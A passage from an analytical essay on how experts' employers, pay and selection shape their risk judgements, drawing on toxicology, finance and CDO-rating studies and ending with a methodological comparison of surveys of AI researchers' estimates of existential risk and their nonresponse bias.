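The influenza dispute involved three people who had already taken sides, so it is weak evidence of how scientists in general divide. Surveys of toxicologists are more useful. For *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic asked members of the public and toxicologists with different employers the same questions about chemical risks. Industry toxicologists saw chemicals as more benign than university and government toxicologists did. The toxicologists had all trained in the same field, which removes the largest difference between the ecologists and molecular biologists in the GM crop study, but they could still differ in specialism and in the chemicals they worked with every day.

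Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues later repeated the survey in Canada (*Intuitive Toxicology II*). British toxicologists in industry also had more favourable attitudes to chemicals than those in universities. Government scientists do not always agree with academics, however. In one survey, senior managers in the British chemical industry held views similar to those of toxicologists in industry and government, but different from those of academics. A panel whose outsiders are government scientists may therefore show a smaller gap between insiders and outsiders than one whose outsiders are academics.

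Insiders and outsiders may also differ more over what to do about a danger than over whether it exists. University of Portsmouth's *Scientists agree chemicals can affect behaviour but industry workers more reluctant* describes a survey about whether pollutants change the behaviour of people and animals. The great majority of scientists, including those in industry, thought they could, but industry scientists were less willing to see behavioural tests added to safety checks. If respondents were asked only whether the danger was "serious enough to regulate", their answers would combine these two judgements and could hide their agreement about the facts.

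Energy researchers have measured something different, which is how sure experts are of their own estimates. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*, pooled 16 elicitations with 169 experts. The experts had estimated what nuclear power, solar power, biofuels, electricity from biomass and carbon capture would cost in 2030. Each gave a middle estimate (the 50th percentile, P50), a low one that costs had only a 10% chance of beating (P10), and a high one that they had only a 10% chance of exceeding (P90). The measure of uncertainty was

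uncertainty range = (P90 − P10) / P50

Dividing the range by the middle estimate makes technologies with very different costs comparable. If an expert expects $80 per megawatt-hour, with a low of $60 and a high of $120, the range is $60, and dividing it by $80 gives 0.75.

Academics and public-sector experts were generally less confident than private-sector experts. In a preprint of the same analysis, Nemet and colleagues found that academics' ranges were about 12% wider, after allowing for the technology, the format of the survey and the expert's region. For the expert in the example, that would mean 0.84 instead of 0.75. Interviewing experts in person widened ranges more, by about 33% compared with surveys by post or online. Academics' ranges were about 21% wider for nuclear power, but for each of the other four technologies the difference was under 4% and statistically indistinguishable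 from zero.

Academics were not always more pessimistic than the private sector, either. Their best-case cost estimates were lower, and therefore more optimistic, for nuclear power and carbon capture, but higher for biofuels. These estimates cover only cost, not how dangerous each technology is.

Even a 12% difference could matter in a risk assessment that reports an average because, as with the seismic panels, wider uncertainty can raise the mean without moving the median. In the lognormal formula, increasing σ by 12%, from 2 to 2.24, makes the mean two-thirds higher. A group that is only less confident can therefore look more pessimistic. Nobody has shown that the energy result carries over to estimates of disasters.

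### Engineers, managers and the certainty trough

Insiders can also disagree with each other, which the comparisons so far don't show because they treat insiders as one group. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

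Feynman described asking three engineers and their manager, in the same room, to write down the chance that an engine failure would end a flight. The engineers' answers were about 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager first wrote that he could not quantify it, then gave 1 in 100,000 when questioned.

This is one of the few cases where the estimates can be checked against later events. The shuttles flew 135 missions, and two ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% if the true risk was 1 in 100 per mission, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000. Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government that the shuttle was reliable so that funding would continue, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

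The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a more general pattern after studying the people who built and used guidance systems for nuclear missiles. People who produce the knowledge about a technology know its weak points and are fairly uncertain. People one step away, such as managers and users committed to the technology, receive the results without the doubts and are the most certain. People who are hostile to the technology or work on a rival are also uncertain. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the middle group forms a dip, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) use the idea in *What are AI researchers worried about?* to argue that people close to a technology are likely to be less certain than people one stage removed.

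If MacKenzie is right, the affiliation gap depends on which insiders an organiser invites, and their job titles matter at least as much as their employer. A panel of shuttle engineers might have differed little from outside rocket specialists, while a panel of their managers would have given a very different answer.

The biotechnology evidence fits the trough less easily. Fouchier had made the virus himself and knew his laboratory better than anyone, yet he gave by far the more confident estimate. The molecular biologists who developed GM crops also tended to view them favourably. One could reply that Fouchier and these biologists were close to the wrong knowledge, since ecologists study what happens in fields and epidemiologists study how infections spread. This reply preserves the idea but makes it harder to test, because "distance" must then mean distance from the knowledge needed to answer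 the question, and people can disagree about which knowledge that is.

### Which way the gap runs, and what discipline has to do with it

When researchers asked about harm, people whose employer made the product saw less of it than outsiders did. This was true for GM crops, GM food and chemicals, and the passive-smoking reviews differed in the same direction. None of these comparisons supports the view that insiders exaggerate harm, but the makers of all these products wanted them to seem safe. Fouchier's early description of his virus suggests that insiders could report more harm than outsiders when they gain from seeming powerful.

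The gap between insiders and outsiders varies too much in size for any single correction to be reliable. In one study of GM crops, it ranged from 13 to 71 percentage points, depending on which groups one compared. The factor of two billion in the influenza dispute came from a handful of assumptions, and different choices by either side would have changed it enormously. The direction of the gap is less consistent for cost forecasts, where academics were more optimistic than industry about some technologies and less optimistic about others.

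Differences between disciplines are a large part of the difficulty. Suppose a regulator who wants to avoid industry influence appoints ten publicly funded scientists to judge GM crops, and they hold the same views as their counterparts in the Scandinavian study. If all ten were molecular biologists, five on average would be favourable. Replacing half of them with ecologists would reduce that to two or three, although neither panel had industry funding. We could not tell from the ecologists' independence whether they were right that ecosystems are unpredictable or whether their training led them to see complexity everywhere.

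Comparing people within one discipline can remove part of what an organiser wants to measure. GM companies employ molecular biologists because they need people who can alter genes. If they hire few ecologists, a panel of their staff will lack the ecologists' worries, which is a selection effect. Holding discipline constant therefore helps to show how a company's money affects a given scientist, but it should not be done when measuring how far a panel of company staff would differ from the wider scientific community. The Scandinavian study included no industry-funded ecologists, so no adjustment can show what one would have thought about GM crops.

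## Does the gap come from who joins or from what they are paid?

The remedy for an affiliation gap depends on its cause. Anonymity helps only if staff are hiding their doubts. If they sincerely see little danger and already did when they were hired, the organiser needs to invite other people. If the job changed their minds, a different pay scheme might eventually help. Finance offers the best evidence on which cause is at work because financiers also invest their own money, so researchers can compare those investments with what their employers were selling.

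### What mortgage managers did with their own homes

House prices in 20 large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. During the boom, banks had pooled mortgages and sold investors claims on the repayments, a business called securitisation. After the crash, many people suspected that the people who ran this business had expected it and kept quiet because they were so well paid. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this suspicion by looking at the homes that securitisation staff owned. Anyone who knew that prices were about to collapse had good reason to sell, or at least to avoid buying more.

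The researchers took names from the attendance list of a securitisation conference in Las Vegas in early 2006, and traced 400 mid-level managers through public property records. They compared these managers with 400 equity analysts at similar firms who studied companies outside housebuilding, and with 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. The first two rows of the table add up the yearly rates for 2004 to 2006, when the bubble was at its height.

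| | Securitisation managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold without a replacement, per 100 homeowners | 9.4 | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Second homes bought or moves to a dearer home, per 100 homeowners | 29.1 | 21.6 | 19.8 |
| Effect of all buying and selling on returns, 2000 to 2010 | −3.8 points | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |

The managers sold less than the other groups and bought more. Their lead over the equity analysts was clearest in 2005, but their lead over the lawyers was small enough to be due to chance. The last row compares each group's returns with what it would have earned by keeping the homes it owned in 2000. All three groups lost by trading, and the managers lost the most.

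Larger bonuses might explain the purchases. Among home buyers, the managers' average income rose by 37% from the pre-boom years to the boom, compared with 16% for the equity analysts. But a manager who foresaw the crash should also have expected the bonuses to stop, and so bought a cheaper home relative to income. Instead, the average price the managers paid rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4 times their income. They also did not shift more of the risk to lenders by borrowing an unusually large share of the price. Some may still have bet against housing through other investments, which property records do not show.

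The people who sold mortgage securities to others had the most to hide. They lost 7.2 points buying and selling their own homes, compared with 1.6 for managers who bought such securities for investors. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the sellers privately expected a crash. An anonymous survey of these managers in 2006 would probably have found as much optimism as a public one.

The managers' sincerity does not explain where their belief came from. Cheng and colleagues point out that bad pay schemes can distort beliefs, and that their tests cannot show why the managers were unaware of the danger. The yearly figures weakly favour the idea that the work made people optimistic over the idea that it attracted people who already loved property. In 2000 the three groups bought second or more expensive homes at almost the same rate, between 5.4 and 5.7 per 100 homeowners, and the managers'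 rate became clearly higher only later. But some of the managers may have joined after 2000, and a natural optimist might not start buying until prices were climbing.

The sampling frame also selects for people who were still in the business near the peak. A trader who had foreseen the crash and left in 2005 would probably not have attended a securitisation conference in January 2006. An organiser who wanted a panel of mortgage experts that year would have invited much the same people as those in the study.

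### Analysts who go quiet and analysts who move up

Stock analysts publish forecasts of companies' profits, so researchers can see when they stop giving an opinion. *The Trouble with Good News* (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 1997) describes a study by Maureen McNichols and Patricia O'Brien of 523 analysts at 129 brokerage firms. The analysts tended to start covering a company when they had favourable information about it and to drop it when the information turned unfavourable, so their last report on the company seldom included the bad news.

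Sun and Liu (2010), in *Analysts’ decision on initiating or discontinuing coverage and future firm performance*, used the same data to check whether analysts' decision to stop covering a company was informative in itself. They compared companies that analysts dropped with companies that had the same rating and kept their coverage. The dropped companies later had worse earnings, even when their last rating had been "strong buy". The evidence from share prices was mixed.

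When pessimistic analysts stop publishing forecasts for a company, the average forecast suffers from nonresponse bias, as a survey would. Suppose ten analysts follow a company, and five expect it to earn $1 a share while five expect $2. If three of the pessimists drop the company, the average published forecast rises from $1.50 to $1.71, even though the seven who remain are all honest. McNichols suggested several motives for dropping a company, including that its management may be a future client of the analyst's firm. If that was the reason, the rise in the average was both an incentive effect and a selection effect, because money influenced which analysts published.

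Promotion can skew the average too. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts between 1983 and 2000 and recorded who moved into or out of the ten most prestigious brokerage firms, where pay was much higher. The most accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up. But among analysts of similar accuracy, those whose forecasts were most often above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down.

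Few analysts moved in any one year, so these effects look small until they accumulate. About 2.7% of experienced analysts at ordinary firms moved up each year, and about 7.8% of those at top firms moved down. If an analyst faces the same yearly chances throughout a long career, the share of it spent at a top firm settles near

share = up / (up + down)

which gives 2.7 / (2.7 + 7.8), or about 26%. This is close to the actual share of analysts at top firms, which was about 23%. An analyst who was always among the most optimistic would have a 5.1% chance of moving up and a 4.8% chance of moving down, so the share would be about 52%. An organiser who invited experts only from the leading firms would get about twice as many such optimists as their numbers in the profession would suggest.

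The prestigious firms may have hired people who were already optimists, which would be pure selection. But other analysts could see who was getting the good jobs, which gave them a reason to raise their own forecasts. Records of job moves cannot separate selection from this incentive. Hong and Kubik found that accuracy counted for less, and optimism for more, when analysts covered companies whose shares their own firm had brought to market, though the statistical evidence was fairly weak. This finding suggests that the firms rewarded optimism because it was good for business.

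### One rating agency, two departments

The best evidence for the incentive explanation comes from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which were central to the 2007 to 2008 crisis. A CDO is a pool of debts that a bank divides into slices. Investors in the safest slice are paid first, and a rating agency decides how much of the pool deserves its top rating, AAA. The agency's fee ultimately comes from the people selling the CDO, who want the AAA slice to be as large as possible.

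Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the slices that one leading agency approved for 916 CDOs with the output of the agency's own model. According to their 2009 draft, the agency departed from the model in the seller's favour 84% of the time, and the average AAA slice was 12.1 percentage points larger than the model supported. The weakest deals received the biggest adjustments. In the bottom fifth, the model justified an AAA rating for 42.6% of the pool on average, but the agency gave it to 69.4%. The CDOs that received the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades, so the analysts' judgement did not improve on the model.

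That comparison shows a bias but not its cause, since the agency might have hired people who sincerely thought CDOs were safe. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, came closer to identifying the cause by comparing two departments of one agency. The ratings department dealt with the banks and helped bring in business. The surveillance department checked each CDO after its sale and had no such role. Both used the same model, but each chose its own inputs.

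For 355 CDOs, the surveillance department reported within six months of the original rating. It assumed that the debts in a CDO were more likely to default together, with a correlation about 15% higher on average than in the original rating. It judged the debts' credit quality to be at least one grade worse in 37% of cases and at least one grade better in only 10%. Its figures were also better predictors of later performance, since the CDOs whose correlation it had raised most were more likely to lose their AAA rating. By those figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA slice that failed the agency's own test, but the agency does not seem to have acted on this.

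The surveillance department had the advantage of working later, when the pool of debts was more complete and the market had sometimes worsened. But the gap between the departments also appeared in pools already complete at the first rating, and in CDOs rated before 2007. Greater skill in the surveillance department is an unlikely explanation, because the ratings department reportedly had better pay and more staff. A selection effect is harder to rule out, because nobody assigned staff to the departments at random, and cautious people may prefer monitoring to dealing with clients.

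Comparing the same department under different levels of pressure avoids part of that problem. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that agencies adjusted their ratings further upwards when a competitor had made more lenient assumptions about a CDO. A rival's assumptions can change an agency's risk of losing the business from one deal to the next, but they don't change the temperament of its staff. An agency could have treated a rival's leniency as honest evidence that the deal was safe, but it would have been poor evidence, because AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them.

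The economists Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper randomly assigned loan officers at commercial banks to different pay schemes and had them assess loan applications. Some schemes changed how risky the officers judged the applications to be. Because the assignment was random, this difference could not have come from who had chosen the job. The experiment shows that pay can change an expert's judgement within a short time. It does not show how much of the mortgage managers' optimism came from pay, or how years in a well-paid job would affect someone's judgement.

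### What bankers feared before the crisis

Few surveys have asked insiders about a danger shortly before it arrived. The Centre for the Study of Financial Innovation (CSFI), a British think tank, regularly asks bankers, regulators and observers of banking to score a list of risks to the industry, which it calls "banana skins". It ran one survey in April and May 2006, a year before the American mortgage market collapsed. It ran the next in February and March 2008, during the crisis but before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. CSFI's *Banking Banana Skins 2008* (2008) gives both rankings.

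| Risk | Rank in 2006 | Rank in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Too much regulation | 1 | 8 |
| Credit risk (borrowers failing to repay) | 2 | 2 |
| Derivatives | 3 | 4 |
| Commodities | 4 | 12 |
| Risk management techniques | 10 | 6 |
| The wider economy | 14 | 5 |
| Management incentives | 26 | 17 |
| Liquidity (banks running short of cash) | Not listed | 1 |
| Credit spreads (the extra interest that risky borrowers pay) | Not listed | 3 |

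The 2006 ranking looks foolish in retrospect because it put regulation first and left out two of the three main problems of 2008. The survey form partly explains this. A panel from CSFI and its sponsor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, chose the risks listed in the 2008 survey. If a panel also chose them in 2006, respondents could not score liquidity because it was not on the list. A PricewaterhouseCoopers partner later pointed out that some respondents had warned in 2006 that defaults could make cash scarce, and that nobody could tell where the risk in derivatives was ending up. Respondents also ranked credit risk second and derivatives third that year, so they were worried about some of the right things.

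Bankers made up 59% of the 376 respondents in 2008, observers 35% and regulators 6%, so the combined ranking mostly reflects the industry's own view. *Regulation, credit risk dominate banking worries* (Fagg, 2006) reports that bankers ranked over-regulation first and credit risk second in 2006. The groups differed most clearly on how well prepared banks were to handle the risks. Investment Executive's *Canadian banks most concerned with commodity risks* (2006) reports that 73% of bankers thought banks were at least moderately well prepared, compared with 63% of regulators and 44% of outsiders. The figure for regulators had risen from 39% in the previous survey, even as the danger was growing.

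The outsiders were closer to the truth, but only on one question about one crisis. They may always be sceptical of banks, in which case they would have been wrong in most years. A fair test would also cover a period when banks were sound, to see whether outsiders recognised it. They were not necessarily independent either, since someone who follows banking closely may well earn a living advising banks.

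Groups can also give the same answer and mean different things by it. In the 2010 survey, bankers, regulators and non-bankers all ranked political interference first, according to Canada Newswire's *Political interference 'now the greatest risk facing the global banking*. Bankers thought politicians were distorting their lending, regulators feared that governments would withdraw support too soon, and non-bankers complained that the rescues had encouraged recklessness. The ranking alone would not show that they disagreed about whether banks needed more protection or less.

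The Bank of England's Systemic Risk Survey, which began in 2008, covers a narrower group of people, those responsible for managing risk or funding at banks, insurers, investment funds and other financial firms. They name the risks that would do most damage to the British financial system and estimate how likely a high-impact event is. In the second half of 2019, their leading concern was British politics, and a pandemic was not among the main risks they named. A few months later, Covid-19 caused a worldwide rush for cash that central banks had to calm. Bankers have no special knowledge of viruses, so this omission is weak evidence about their judgement of finance. The survey also excludes outsiders, so it cannot show whether they would have done better.

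In a 2012 draft of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng and colleagues also studied property lawyers and found that they did better with their own homes than securitisation managers did. Ordinary lawyers did not do significantly better in the published study. Knowing about property without working in securitisation seems to have helped. Property lawyers also earned fees from the housing boom, so a financial interest in rising prices did not distort the judgement of everyone who had one. The surveillance department supports the same conclusion, because its staff were insiders with relevant knowledge who did not have to win the next deal.

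### What behaviour could reveal about AI staff

Nobody seems to have done an equivalent study of people at frontier AI companies, and the housing study would be hard to copy. The most obvious evidence is whether employees sell their shares. A homeowner who sells before a crash keeps the money, but someone who expects AI to kill everyone gains nothing by selling shares. A sale would be better evidence that the employee expects strict regulation or disappointing profits. Cheng and colleagues preferred homes to company shares partly because loyalty affects whether people sell their employer's stock. Many employees with most of their wealth in one company will also sell some shares to spread the risk, so a researcher would need to compare them with staff at other fast-growing technology companies who had similar amounts at stake.

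Savings have a different problem. A person who expects the world to end soon has less reason to save for retirement, but the effect is small unless the fear is extreme. If the yearly risk is h, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is

1 − (1 − h)¹⁰

Some AI researchers have publicly put the chance of an AI catastrophe over the decade at 10%, or about 1% a year. Ordinary differences in age, income and family would probably hide any effect this had on saving. A 50% chance is about 7% a year, and its effect might be visible. Even then, low savings would not show that someone was worried, because people who expect AI to make everyone rich also have less reason to save.

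A departure is more informative when the person gave up a lot to leave, as Jacob Coxon did. To learn about the workforce, a researcher would need a record of everyone who left, including those who said nothing, and of what each gave up. Leaving is still an imperfect measure of fear, since some people stay because they are afraid and think they can make the technology safer.

These measures can separate selection from incentive only if something other than employees' beliefs has changed their financial stake. Chance differences in hiring date might do that. Suppose a company's valuation jumps in March, and engineers hired in February received shares at the old price while those hired in April received them at the new one. The two groups probably held similar views when they arrived, but the February group is now much richer and has more to lose. If their confidential estimates of the danger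 later diverge, the money is the most likely reason. If the two groups' estimates stay similar but differ from those of engineers who turned down the same job, the gap probably comes from who joined.

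## How AI risk estimates change with the list of people invited

Surveys are currently the main evidence of how dangerous AI researchers think their technology is. Their headline estimates range from 3% to about 50%. The organisers asked different questions, but they also invited very different people.

The best-known survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research group AI Impacts. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They invited everyone they could reach who had published the year before at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. The median respondent saw a 5% chance of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London (UCL), drew their list of invitees from arXiv, a website where researchers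 post papers, often before a journal accepts them. They asked people to name their greatest worry about AI, and 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm such as human extinction.

Two smaller groups gave far higher estimates in early 2026. One was the attendees of a summit for AI safety leaders, and 59 of them let the organisers publish their answers. The other was the audience at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the survey of that audience.

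| People invited | Date | Answers | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at six AI venues (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | 2,778 from 18,459 working addresses | Probability that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| Authors of AI papers on arXiv (O’Donovan and colleagues) | June to July 2024 | 4,260 analysed, from 99,516 invited | The one thing about AI that worries you most | 3.4% named existential risk |
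| AI experts | 2025 | 111 | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agreed |
| People attending an AI safety summit | February 2026 | 59 published | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25% |
| Audience for a talk at Harvard (Kestin and Soares) | March 2026 | 89 from about 180 attending | As in the first row, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | Median between 40% and 60% |

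Only the first and last rows use nearly the same wording, and their medians differ by a factor of about ten.

### One question, several lists

Kestin and Soares took their question from the AI Impacts survey but told people to assume that nobody would do much to stop the AI companies, which rules out one way of avoiding a disaster. They also had people choose from seven ranges instead of writing in a number. AI had advanced a good deal since 2023 as well. Nobody has measured how much each of these differences affected the answers, but the choice of audience probably mattered most. The respondents had given up an evening to hear why AI might kill everyone. Soares, one of the book's authors, gave the talk, although the median of about 50% comes from answers given before it.

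The summit shows a similar pattern. The lowest published answer from its participants was 5%, the same as the median among AI Impacts' respondents. People who think the danger is negligible rarely work in AI safety, and the organisers would have had little reason to invite them. The question also covered extinction from any cause, so some of the 25% may reflect other risks.

An older survey allows a cleaner comparison because people on four invitation lists answered the same question at about the same time. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked them to assume that machines would one day match humans at most jobs. They then asked how likely the long-run effect was to be extremely bad, which they described as an existential catastrophe.

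| List | Answers | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| People at two Oxford conferences on human-level AI | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 8% |
| Members of the Greek association for AI | 26 of 250 | 6% |

People who had travelled to Oxford to discuss human-level AI thought disaster four times as likely as members of a Greek professional body did. The overall average, which Müller and Bostrom gave as 18%, therefore depended on how many people on each list replied. If the Greek members had replied at the same rate as the Oxford visitors, with the same answers as the 26 who did reply, the average would have been about 12%.

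Changing the list affects the estimates much less when the new invitees resemble the old ones. AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2022 and added four venues in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that people who had published at the original two held much the same views as the other respondents. The added venues also publish work by academic AI researchers, so the comparison doesn't show how estimates would change with a very different list.

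Even surveys that use the same list can give different results. AI Impacts asked authors from the original two conferences how likely it is that human-level AI will turn out extremely badly, and the median was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. In 2019, another team asked authors from those conferences the same question. About 20% replied, and the median was 2%. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from one popular answer to the next when only a few percent of the sample changes.

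### How much the wording matters

In 2023 Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction, which lets readers see how wording affected the answers of similar groups. One question was about AI advances in general, another was only about disasters caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third covered the next 100 years.

| Version | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
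|---|---|---|
| AI advances in general | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances, next 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind. Yet the median estimate was twice as high for the narrower question, probably because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. The change in wording moved the median by five percentage points among people from the same list, which is as large as the median for the broader question.

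Nearly all respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general extinction question. The lower mean is odd because respondents had to assume that human-level AI would exist, which should make a catastrophe more likely. Dividing 100% among five outcomes may have reduced the highest answers.

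Other people have been far more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they were first shown the chances of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning. AI researchers are more used to numbers. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey she led, Katja Grace points out that someone who wants to give a tiny number in whole percentages would naturally write 0% or 1%, not 5%.

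The *FAQ* concedes that the question's breadth is a drawback. The question covers severe disempowerment as well as extinction. Severe disempowerment could leave everyone alive, and some respondents wrote that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind. A headline saying that AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction therefore overstates their answers.

### A top worry is not a probability

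O'Donovan and colleagues object to probability questions altogether. In their view, asking researchers for probabilities implies that they have privileged access to the future, when their expertise is in building AI and not in forecasting its effects on society. A single figure, they add, also hides how uncertain researchers are and how much they disagree. A question about extinction limits the discussion to a danger the organisers chose, and they note that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk. They preferred to let people describe their worries in their own words.

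The criticism of single figures applies to how people quote the survey, but the full set of answers shows disagreement. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared researchers' answers with those of 241 AI models. Kauk found that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%, so the median of 5% summarizes their views poorly.

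The open question shows which worry comes first for people, but not how likely they think any of the risks is. Suppose 100 researchers each see a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction and a 95% chance that it will cause widespread misinformation. If all of them name misinformation because it is already happening, the UCL method would record 0% for existential risk, while the AI Impacts method would record a median of 10%. If instead three of them named extinction and the other 97 thought it impossible, the UCL figure would be 3% and the AI Impacts median would be zero. We therefore can't conclude from UCL's 3.4% that researchers consider extinction unlikely, or from AI Impacts' 5% that they worry much about it.

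The two surveys agree more closely where their questions were similar. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of eleven scenarios. In the UCL survey, misinformation came third, behind malicious use and misuse, with 8.8% of answers. The UCL team sorted the answers into 51 categories and none reached 11%, so the low figure for existential risk partly reflects the number of categories.

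The result also depends on how they drew the categories. They counted "alignment and control", which covers whether AI will do what people want, separately from existential risk, and 4.0% of answers fell there. Two smaller categories, for superintelligent or sentient AI and for loss of human agency, had 2.0% and 1.0%. Combining all four would give 10.4%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one. That is close to the 10.6% for malicious use, the largest category. The combined figure is too broad, because a person who worries about uncontrollable AI need not be thinking of extinction, but the 3.4% for existential risk alone may be too narrow.

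### One survey with two response rates

O’Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for the UCL survey, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. Both are correct, because the higher rate counts everyone who started the survey and the lower one counts only the responses analysed. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses, keeping only completed surveys with a "yes" on the consent form.

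AI Impacts compares its own 15% with the 4%, which exaggerates the difference slightly. Its 15% includes people who answered some questions but did not finish. Its organisers also removed addresses that bounced before they calculated the rate. Counting the same stage in each survey gives a fairer comparison:

| Stage | UCL, 2024 | AI Impacts, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened or started | 7.6% | 17.7% |
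| Finished | 5.3% | 14.4% |

AI Impacts had a higher response rate by either measure. It offered $50 or an equivalent reward and sent at least four reminders, while UCL offered no reward and sent two. A lower response rate leaves more room for bias but doesn't prove there is any. The UCL team acknowledges that people interested in such questions are unlikely to represent the whole field perfectly.

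### The defence against nonresponse bias

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey did not take part. If worried researchers were more willing to answer, the survey would overstate concern in the field. AI Impacts has several replies to this suspicion.

The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. People could still guess that the survey covered risk, since the invitation named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys. In 2022 Grace had tried invitations with different logos, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, which is known for warning about extinction. Before reminders, the response rate for each logo was 8% or 9%. She had also changed other parts of the invitation, so this was not a careful experiment, but a famous name does not seem to have attracted many extra people.

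Offering $50 for a response should bring in people who care more about the money than about the future of AI. The organisers tested this by offering the reward to 5% of their list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers offered the money to everyone.

In 2023, 95% of respondents reached the end of the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts calculated that the median answer to the extinction question would still be 5% if the least worried 5% of people had dropped out and another 5%, also the least worried, had skipped the question. This answers the objection that sceptics quit when they reached the questions about extinction, but it applies only to people who opened the survey. Of the 15,681 people who did not respond, only 492 (3%) had looked at it and left without answering anything.

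To learn how non-respondents differed, the organisers looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. The differences in gender and seniority matter little to the result, because only about one person in ten in either sample was a woman and seniority had little effect on people's estimates. The shortage of people from Asia probably lowered the estimate of risk, if anything, because respondents who took their first degree there gave a median of 10%, against 5% for those educated in Europe or North America.

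The strongest reply is that respondents with little interest in the subject gave the same median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment as the whole sample, 5%. The organisers asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, and this group answered "very little" or "a little", which meant that the topic had come up in conversation a few times at most. They are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour answering questions to warn the world about AI, so the 5% does not depend on campaigners having flooded the survey.

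### What the defence does not rule out

The last argument treats thinking about a danger as a sign of worrying about it, but a person can be uneasy about AI without having thought about it much. The Harvard audience was highly self-selected, yet Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between how much people had heard about the danger and how high they rated it before the talk. Newcomers gave estimates similar to those of people who knew the arguments well, so a check for bias that looked only at newcomers would have found nothing wrong. However, only 16 of the 89 had heard little or nothing before, and they had chosen a talk with an alarming title, whereas AI Impacts sent a vague email. The comparison therefore shows only that the check could miss this kind of bias, not that AI Impacts' sample has it.

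The median could also be wrong even if campaigners did not respond in large numbers. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, 58% of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. If exactly half of the people on the list held that view, they would have had to respond at a rate of 17%, and the others at 13%, to produce the observed 58%. Any larger difference would mean that the true median was below 5%. A gap of four percentage points would be hard to detect from citations, sex or region, and the published checks do not rule it out.

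AI Impacts has a little evidence on why people refuse to take part. In 2024 it gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why, and twelve out of tens of thousands did. Two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One disliked its use in arguing for a slowdown, and the other thought long-term risks drew attention away from present problems. AI Impacts treats this as a hint that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents refuse because of their opinions. If all of that tenth would have answered below 5%, and the remaining non-respondents were like the people who took part, the share giving 5% or more would fall from 58% to 53%, which would narrowly leave the median unchanged.

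The defence concerns only the median, and other popular figures are more sensitive to who responds. In 2023, 47% of those who got the general extinction question put the risk at 10% or more. If such people were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be 31%. Without any assumptions about the non-respondents, the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 92%, though it is surely not at either extreme. The same caution applies to the later survey, cited in defence of AI companies' sincerity, in which over half of researchers put the risk at 10% or more.

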